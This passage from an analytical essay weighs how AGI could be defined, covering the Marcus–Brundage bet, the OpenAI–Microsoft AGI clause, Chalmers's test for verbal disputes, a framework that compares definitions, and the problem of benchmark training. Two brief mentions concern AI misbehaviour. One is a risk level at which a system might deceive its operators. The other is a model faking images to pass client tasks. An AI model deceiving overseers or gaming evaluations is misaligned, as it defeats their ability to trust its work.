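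Financial markets offer another kind of evidence. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI to cause explosive growth. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract their money. The market did not seem to react to Huang's announcement. But interest rates reflect the economic effects investors expect from AI, and a generally intelligent system might be too expensive or too tightly regulated to cause explosive growth.

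### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus already had a standard of his own. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* divides the tasks by the level of human ability they require.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and jokes |
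| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
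| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help |
| | Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

The terms of the bet between Brundage and Marcus specify several things that claims about AGI usually leave open. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but people may adapt a system to a task at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The terms exclude physical tasks. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides the result. Brundage donates $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus donates $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the stakes favour Brundage only if he is more than 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, confident of winning.

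The two men later had to refine even these terms, specifying that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. They also narrowed the mathematics task to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, and proposed that a system should succeed on 20 papers out of 20. The judges must still decide what counts as "Pulitzer-calibre".

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but after Huang's post he pointed to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, several of which look more like superintelligence. The timing favours Marcus, who agreed the bet about ten months before that definition came out. But Forrester is right about the difficulty. A system that could do all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the four hardest to reach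 eight, and very few people have both written a Pulitzer-calibre book and made a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A system that managed five might still be as versatile as an ordinary adult, so failing the bet would not refute Huang.

According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That claim soon became doubtful. The Navier–Stokes solution is a serious candidate for the ninth task, although the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery and how much people contributed. Astra's work on formalising the proof counts towards the tenth. Its near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's memory settings counts towards the fourth, though those small grid puzzles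 fall far short of "almost any new video game".

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so any technology it built after reaching AGI would fall outside the deal. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an agreement like this needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter. According to Aguilera Briones, public accounts suggest that it was initially up to OpenAI to decide whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore have limited Microsoft's rights by applying a vague definition to its own product.

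In December 2024 the technology outlet The Information reported a much more exact rule. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made sense for a contract, because it protected the investors' returns until they had received, or could expect to receive, what OpenAI had promised them. But it works poorly as a definition of general intelligence. A narrow system that discovered profitable drugs could qualify, while a system that could do everything people can might not if competitors offered the same thing and drove down the price. The rule is also less exact than it appears, since somebody has to judge whether a system is able to generate profits that it has not yet made.

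In October 2025 the companies introduced a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and its cloud service would be the only one to offer API access to OpenAI's models until then. The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI.

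| Date | How the parties would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI would decide, according to public accounts | Which technology Microsoft could license |
| 2023, reported in 2024 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research methods |
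| April 2026 | No role for AGI in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms |

The panel made the decision more independent, which mattered because OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. But the announcement named no benchmark or threshold for the panel to use, and in February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition had not changed. Unless the contract gave them a clear definition to apply, experts who disagreed about what AGI means would still have disagreed on the panel.

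The April 2026 terms replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Aguilera Briones cautions that the change does not prove the companies found the old rule unworkable, because they have not explained it. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have started a process that could end Microsoft's exclusive rights. Brockman's announcement of the AGI era, about four months after the April change, had no such effect under the published terms.

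### Taking the word away

Some disputes exist only because the parties use a word differently. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a way to identify them. The parties try to restate their disagreement without the contested word. If they find a sentence they still disagree about, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, the dispute is not merely verbal. Otherwise, it probably is.

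The classic example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that it always faces him. Does he go round the squirrel? He does if that means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its side, then behind it. Once people stop saying "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree on every movement of the man and the squirrel.

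If nobody discussing Astra could use "AGI", "general intelligence" or any similar term, much of the argument would continue, but its parts would need different treatment.

| What people would still disagree about | Kind of disagreement | How to make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Astra fails at simple things that an eight-year-old can do | Fact | Give both the same tasks |
| Whether AI can do eight of the ten tasks | Fact | Wait for the judges |
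| Whether written notes can replace lasting memory at work | Fact | Compare results on long projects |
| Nothing, once "broad" and "as able as a person" have separate names | Use of a word | Adopt the separate names |
| Who may announce a milestone that affects investment or law | What the word should govern | Argue about interests and authority |

The first row comes from Toby Walsh, who told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra had no such failures. People could find out whether he is right without agreeing on a definition of AGI. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is similar. They present it as evidence about AGI, but the judges only have to decide whether AI can do the tasks.

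The dispute about memory is partly about facts and partly about the meaning of "learning". Forrester says that Astra's learning "dies with the run", while Brockman considers it a detail whether memories are stored in a model's parameters or written in a notebook. Both accept that Astra can use notes, but they may disagree about how well notes would serve an employee over several months. A long trial could settle that question. If the notes worked perfectly and somebody still denied that this was real learning, the remaining dispute would be about the word, unless that person could name something else that real learning would make possible.

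Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives clearer examples of disagreement over the word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because the first large language models could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, though not very well. He treats generality as separate from level of ability. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Both could accept that early models were broad and needed vast amounts of data, so they would not have contradicted each other if one had called the models "broad" and the other had called them "inefficient learners".

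Some disagreements in Musser's article are harder to resolve. Ben Goertzel says that Astra helps him work faster but does nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Researchers can test whether Astra has a creative spark if the term means producing original ideas that experts find valuable. But if Goertzel would say a system lacked the spark no matter what it produced, he needs to explain what else he means by it.

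Chalmers's method is hardest to apply to Maudlin's dispute with Chen and colleagues. They could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. If he cannot use the word "intelligent", Maudlin might say that the model does not reach its answers in a way similar enough to ours. How similar the processes are is a factual question, and the answer may affect predictions, since a system that merely stored answers would fail on new questions. Maudlin might instead say that the model does not understand anything. Chalmers allows that some concepts may be so basic that we cannot restate a dispute about them in simpler words. If understanding is one of them, failing to restate the dispute would not show that it is verbal.

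People can agree on the facts and on what "AGI" means and still disagree about what the term should be used for. Marcus's complaint about "corporate fiat" is mainly about authority. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation, asked in Information Age why economic value should define the threshold when it leaves out care and ethical judgement. One commenter on Leiter Reports thought that a major reason to ask whether language models have human intelligence is to decide whether they have moral status. A definition based on freelance work would be little help in deciding that, even if everyone used it consistently.

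Two lawyers disputing the clause with Microsoft could have agreed about everything a model could do and known how each side used "AGI", but they would still have fought over which use the contract adopted, because a great deal of money depended on it. The companies eventually did something close to what Chalmers recommends by removing the word from the terms and specifying the dates on which the rights and payments would end.

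### One claim under five definitions

Aguilera Briones offers a more systematic way to see how much a verdict depends on the definition. His Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) evaluates definitions rather than AI systems. He groups the definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, replacement of paid work, a position on a grid of levels, a profile of mental abilities, or efficient learning. A sixth position is that a single shared definition is neither available nor desirable.

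He then rates one example from each family as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on a test's result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it states the role of autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether the rule stays comparable over time. He does not add up the ratings, so a good average cannot hide a serious weakness.

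He tried out the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. He wrote the claim himself to represent a common argument from 2023 to 2025.

| Family | Agreed result | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
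| Paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| Grid of levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Profile of abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of weak long-term memory |
| Efficient learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of low scores on new puzzles |
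| No shared definition | Low | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Refuses to give one |

Only the first family could be used to certify the claim. The claim requires a system to outperform a well-educated adult only on many tasks, which its supporters can choose after seeing what the system does well. The phrase "a well-educated adult" makes this sound more demanding than it is. *A Definition of AGI* also compares systems with a well-educated adult, but it requires a system to match that adult across the whole profile of abilities, including memory.

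One objection to the stricter definitions is that a system that does most of what an educated adult does for a living should not have to match that adult's memory or solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this objection has force but classifies it as an argument for choosing one definition over another. In terms of Chalmers's method, it concerns what the word should govern, and more test results will not settle it.

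The exercise has serious limits, most of which he acknowledges. He chose the definitions, set the criteria, did all the scoring and wrote the claim. Nobody has shown that other people would give the same ratings. He also reconstructed the example for the task-performance family himself, so its poor ratings partly reflect his loose wording. The *Nature* comment is a stronger real example because it requires "almost all" cognitive tasks, not just many. However, its rejection of any exact threshold would count against it on the first criterion.

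His evidence, from 2024 and 2025, is also out of date. The newest models do far better on ARC-AGI-2 than the competition entry he cited, so the main evidence for the verdict in the fifth row no longer holds. The "Emerging" rating was for 2023 language models, and the finding about memory came from GPT-5. Anyone who wants to know whether Astra is AGI would have to repeat the exercise with current results.

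A new round might produce less disagreement, because a sufficiently capable system could pass under all five families of definitions at once, and people could then reach a verdict without choosing between them. Aguilera Briones argues that we cannot assume more evidence about capabilities will end the dispute, because the definitions embody different values. But the choice between definitions matters most while systems are strong by some standards and weak by others, as Astra is.

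DAF-AGI also includes an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may change it. The audit does not assume that an interested party is wrong. Forrester does better on it than Huang, who published no criteria that anyone could check. Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, over a year before it applied them to Astra, but it wrote the criteria, judged the result and sells advice based on that result.

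Aguilera Briones intends the audit mainly to help governments that use definitions written elsewhere. He cites an index covering 19 Latin American countries, which together produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. A government in that position may have little influence over a laboratory's definition of AGI, but it can examine the definition before writing it into law and refuse later changes. He admits that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his approach, and the audit is meant to record interests of this kind.

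## Whether AGI should have an operational definition

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with fixed dates because they only needed a clear rule for their contract. People who study AI disagree about whether anyone else needs an exact definition. Some want one now, and others think it can wait. Still others doubt that a neutral definition is possible, want to drop the term, or think a definition must come from a theory of intelligence.

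### Measurement and governance

Morris and colleagues want shared operational definitions of performance, generality and autonomy so that people can compare models, assess risks and give policymakers clear criteria. They link the levels of their grid to particular dangers. A system at the "Expert" level would make fewer mistakes than a weaker one but could displace many workers, and one at the "Exceptional" level might deceive its operators. A government could prepare safeguards for a level before any system reached it, as long as someone could tell when one did. *A Definition of AGI* adds that the term is a "constantly moving goalpost", which makes it hard to discuss how far away AGI is.

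However, neither framework yet gives a result that both sides of a dispute would have to accept, because one does not specify the tasks and the other leaves the grading to each grader's judgment. *A Definition of AGI* also concedes that its equal weights are one option among many. If a regulator banned a product because of its score, the company could commission another evaluation that scored it differently.

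*A Definition of AGI* also lists dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer new pathogens, "Cyberwarfare AI" could attack power grids and financial systems, and "Recursive AI" could do all AI research without people. A regulator who worries about pandemics should test for Pandemic AI directly instead of waiting for AGI.

Supporters of a definition can reply that a somewhat arbitrary threshold may still be useful. Setting legal adulthood at eighteen is somewhat arbitrary, for example, but the rule is easy to apply and roughly tracks maturity. Separate tests for each danger also miss the dangers nobody has thought of, which a broadly capable system might cause. This is a good reason to measure generality but a weaker reason to define AGI, because a law could refer to a particular score on a particular test without using the term.

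### A rough definition for now

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, answered the complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss by pointing out that people had done useful work on numbers and self-driving cars without precise definitions of either. He adopted Nilsson's employment test for the time being and expected to choose another definition within 20 years, as AGI came closer. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation in 2026 to driving from Chicago towards the Bay Area, where the driver can head west for days without deciding whether Santa Cruz counts as part of it.

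In *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*, Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In Toner's view, this vagueness did not matter when AGI was far off, because people mainly used the term to contrast general systems with narrow ones.

People need some idea of what AGI is to know when they are near it. Toner explains that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. But its abilities are so uneven that it may meet one definition long before another. Models of GPT-5's generation, for instance, did far better on tests of mental abilities than on freelance work.

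People can wait to make the definition more precise until a decision requires it, provided they haven't already made commitments that depend on the vague term. An employer choosing accounting software only needs to know how well it does accounts. OpenAI and Microsoft, however, made commitments in 2019 that depended on the term. Muehlhauser advised revisiting the definition as AGI approached, and a leading company has now announced the AGI era. His position therefore supports choosing either a more exact definition or several narrower terms now.

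### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people will never agree on the proper use of some concepts, although their disputes are reasonable. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles that has no points, official judges or end of season. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for swerve. The champions are whichever team plays the game best, and every team's supporters say that theirs does. A brilliant display of fast bowling can give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to switch sides. But no general principle shows that speed matters more than direction.

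Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept and used democracy as one of his real examples. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" meets several of these conditions. The last column shows whether AGI meets each of the seven.

| Condition | Democracy | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The term credits something with a valued achievement | Yes | Usually, though a regulator may use it as a warning |
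| The achievement has several parts | Removing governments, equal access to office, taking part in politics | Breadth, skill, efficient learning, perhaps autonomy |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| What counts may change with circumstances | Yes | Yes, as it did after chess |
| Each side knows that others use the term differently | Yes | Yes, among researchers |
| All sides look to a shared example | A long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality | Human intelligence |
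| Competition between the uses improves the achievement | Gallie was unsure | It has produced better tests, but also hype |

Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones. If two teams were playing different games, both could be champions and their supporters would have nothing to argue about. Some disputes about AGI are confused in this way, and separate names for "broad" and "efficient at learning" would end them. But two researchers might both take human intelligence as their example and disagree about whether its most important part is learning or useful work. New names would not settle which part deserves the money and attention that "AGI" attracts.

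Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, explain such disputes by conflicts of values. They consider intelligence a "thick" concept, which describes and evaluates at the same time, as "health" does. A definition of AGI therefore has to take a view on which abilities are worth having:

- OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which favours paid work over, say, looking after one's own parents.
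- Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. They mention that robots lag behind other AI, but that does not explain why plumbing should count for less than poetry.
- Most tests measure one system working alone, although people achieve a great deal in groups.
- Many definitions treat intelligence as skill at reaching whatever goals a system has, so the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing does not count.

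Even a shared vocabulary involves such choices. The best scale for comparing models may not be the best for assessing risks, and which risks people assess depends on what they fear most.

One objection is that values can guide the choice of a measure without making its results subjective. Doctors measure blood pressure because they value health, but their values don't affect whether a reading of 120 is correct. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart can accept this, since they ask people who define AGI to state their value judgments openly and to let more of those affected take part. Their argument therefore allows many operational definitions of AGI, though none of them would be neutral.

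Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term "AGI" also misleads researchers about their goals. Because they all use the same term, they seem to agree on what they are trying to build, so they do not discuss it. The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities.

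The paper also considers the reply that better definitions would solve the problem. It concedes that they might, and that *Levels of AGI* already makes some of the disagreements clearer. But it argues that people often want AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. It also predicts that the word will encourage hype however carefully researchers define it. These are good reasons not to organise a field around AGI, but they do not count against measuring how general a system is.

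### Dropping the term

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and it immediately affected the war. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as clear or its effects as immediate. They also find a serious flaw in each of three kinds of definition.

| Basis of the definition | Flaw |
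|---|---|
| Effects on the world, as in OpenAI's charter | They depend on law and on how firms use AI, so a laboratory cannot test for them |
| Humanlike internal workings | Researchers cannot easily observe them, and a system can pass a behavioural test without them |
| Behaviour on benchmarks | Developers can raise the scores without making the system more useful |

Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that businesses and governments have no reason to act differently when a company announces AGI. They forecast that the economic effects will take decades, because firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise. If firms instead adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity, a new capability could matter soon after it appears.

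In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) object to the term on political grounds, calling it a "vague signifier" that helps companies attract public money and avoid regulation. For example, they cite former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said AI's emissions need not worry us because AGI will solve climate change. OpenAI's leaders have also distanced themselves from the term. Besides Altman's remark about marketing, Siegler quotes Brockman calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the same briefing where he welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

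People find it hard to give up the term "AGI". Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, observes that many say AGI is not well specified and then discuss when it will arrive. They may have a good reason to want a word like it, because when a narrow system takes over one kind of work, people can move to another, but a general system could take over that work too. A list of separate capabilities might not make that difference clear.

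Those who would drop the term can answer that a description is more useful. "AI that can do any desk job more cheaply than a person" identifies what to worry about, and anyone can check later whether a forecast about it was right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capable of improving itself without limit might be an exception to their view, and they want early warning of it. But they point out that AGI could arrive after such a system or long before it. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is making progress is more relevant to this danger than a verdict on whether Astra is AGI.

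### Starting from a theory

The AGI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". On either view, success at many tasks is not enough to show that a system is intelligent, because its developers may have prepared it for each one.

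The history of temperature measurement supports this approach, since scientists needed a theory of heat to know when a thermometer was unreliable. With a theory like Wang's, people might likewise have realized sooner that chess was a poor test of intelligence.

Researchers have not agreed on a theory of intelligence, and even an agreed theory would need a test. A bacterium adapts with very little knowledge and few resources, so it could meet Wang's definition of intelligence unless the definition includes a threshold for AGI. Setting that threshold again raises the questions of which tasks and whose performance to use as the standard.

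*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines AGI by five conditions on a system's architecture. It acknowledges that the label "true intelligence" is contestable but presents the conditions as free of value judgments. Choosing to require a particular component is still a judgment, even if whether a system has that component may be a matter of fact. If a system without it could do everything people can, most people would probably conclude that the requirement was wrong.

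Defenders of a theory do not need everyone to accept it in advance. If measures of adaptation were better than average benchmark scores at predicting which models would cope with an unfamiliar job, even sceptics would have reason to use them. Researchers normally establish construct validity this way. They need tests from the beginning, because if they waited for a finished theory, they would have nothing to check it against.

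### Training to the test

A common argument against any fixed test is that developers will train for it until passing it means very little. Suppose 20% of new models have some broad ability. The table shows how training for the test could change what a result reveals about a model.

| | Before developers train for the test | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the ability that pass | 90% | 90% |
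| Models without it that pass | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that a model has the ability if it passes | 69% | 27% |
| Chance that a model has the ability if it fails | 3% | 6% |

Training a model for a test turns a pass from strong evidence of AGI into weak evidence. A fail still counts heavily against the model, so the test can remain useful for showing that a system is not AGI.

Training for a test does not always make a pass weaker evidence of ability, though. Most people train for their driving test, and they learn to drive because the examiner takes them onto real roads. The argument works only if there is an easier way to pass than acquiring the ability, as there is when an exam's questions are published. Testing an agent on unseen projects from paying clients makes shortcuts harder, although GPT-5.5's faked images show that they are still possible.

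*A Definition of AGI* recommends rephrasing questions or replacing them with similar ones, and it does not treat success on a dataset as proof that a model has mastered the underlying task. Changing the questions should expose a model that has memorised answers. It is less likely to expose one trained on thousands of puzzles of the same kind, because that model would also do well on similar new puzzles. Such training may partly explain GPT-5.6's sharp drop on ARC-AGI-3. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt whether such benchmarks do more good than harm, because media attention gives companies another reason to chase the top score.

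Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create new benchmarks that are easy for people yet impossible for AI. This standard is much harder to train for, since developers cannot practise on a test that does not exist yet. However, it is not quite operational, because a failure to create such a benchmark might only mean that nobody tried hard enough.

A more exact version could give a hundred independent testers three months after a model's release to find tasks that most people can do and the model cannot. The result would be definite, but comparisons over time would be less reliable because different models would face different tests. The argument about training therefore counts against defining AGI by a fixed set of questions, but it does not rule out a definition that fixes how testers write and grade new ones.

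### Moving standards

When AI passes a test and critics respond with a harder one, AI's supporters often accuse them of bad faith. The accusation is fair if the critics had promised to accept the result, but people can also change a test because they have learned that it was a poor indicator of general intelligence. MIRI recounts that in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. Anyone who shared his view had good reason to abandon it after the chess programs of the 1990s.

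Muehlhauser says that in the 1960s he might have taken a self-driving car as a sign that AGI had arrived. Google's car turned out to rely on what he calls "cheats", such as precise maps of almost every road in the country.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that flexibility in the real world has always been central to AGI, and that developers can often game benchmarks. If so, the concept of AGI has stayed the same and only the tests have changed. This defence is convincing when critics can name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate and that the successful system still lacks.

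Marcus has changed his own criteria. According to Morris and colleagues, he proposed five tasks in 2022, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. The other four reappear in some form in his bet with Brundage, which has no physical tasks but adds Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so the newer list is easier in one respect and much harder in others. But he published both lists well before OpenAI announced the AGI era, so he did not revise them in response to that announcement.

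People also lower the standard for AGI. *AGI is Here* describes recent models as "minimum viable AGI", but acknowledges that people often use "AGI" for systems that also keep learning and control robots. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare they have built AGI, because their valuations may depend partly on the promise of building it.

Changing the standard is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, because honest and dishonest people both have reasons to do it. People show good faith more clearly when they explain what was wrong with the old test, choose the new one before they know the results, and say in advance what they will conclude if a system passes. The bet between Marcus and Brundage looks much better by these standards than Huang's two announcements.

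### Autonomy and embodiment

Autonomy and embodiment divide more easily than general intelligence into parts that people can measure separately, so the five positions apply to them differently.

| Position | Autonomy | Embodiment |
|---|---|---|
| Governance needs a definition | Strong case, because a law can require human approval and inspectors can check for it | Weak case, because safety rules for robots can refer to speed, force and location |
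| A rough definition will do for now | No longer, because companies already deploy agents that act without approval | Yes for most engineering, where "robot" is clear enough |
| Every definition expresses values | Partly, since anyone can count interventions but people disagree about which ones matter | Less so, except where embodiment affects judgments about consciousness or moral status |
| Narrower terms are better | Yes, if people report the parts together | Yes, for describing machines |
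| A theory has to come first | Only for self-government and self-maintenance | Yes, for claims about what minds need |

Level schemes for autonomy are less neutral than they look. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite critics of the levels of driving automation, who argue that a supposedly technical scale promotes a future of automated cars designed by experts. A 1-to-5 scale for AI agents can also make level 5 look like the goal, even for tasks that people would rather supervise. A record of which actions need approval avoids implying that fewer approvals are better.

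Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between an AI system's capability and the power people give it also makes autonomy easier to define. A company can check and change an agent's permissions in its settings, but it has no comparable setting for general intelligence.

Splitting autonomy into parts can hide how the parts interact. An agent that can work for a week, run any code and act without approval is more dangerous than an agent with only one of these features. A regulator who received a report on each feature from a different department might miss the combination, so one report on each agent should cover all three features.

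Replacing "embodiment" with narrower terms loses very little. An engineer who knows a robot's sensors, its range of movement and how it responds to damage learns nothing from being told that it is embodied. The general term is still useful to scientists who claim that thought depends on a body, as long as they say which kind they mean.
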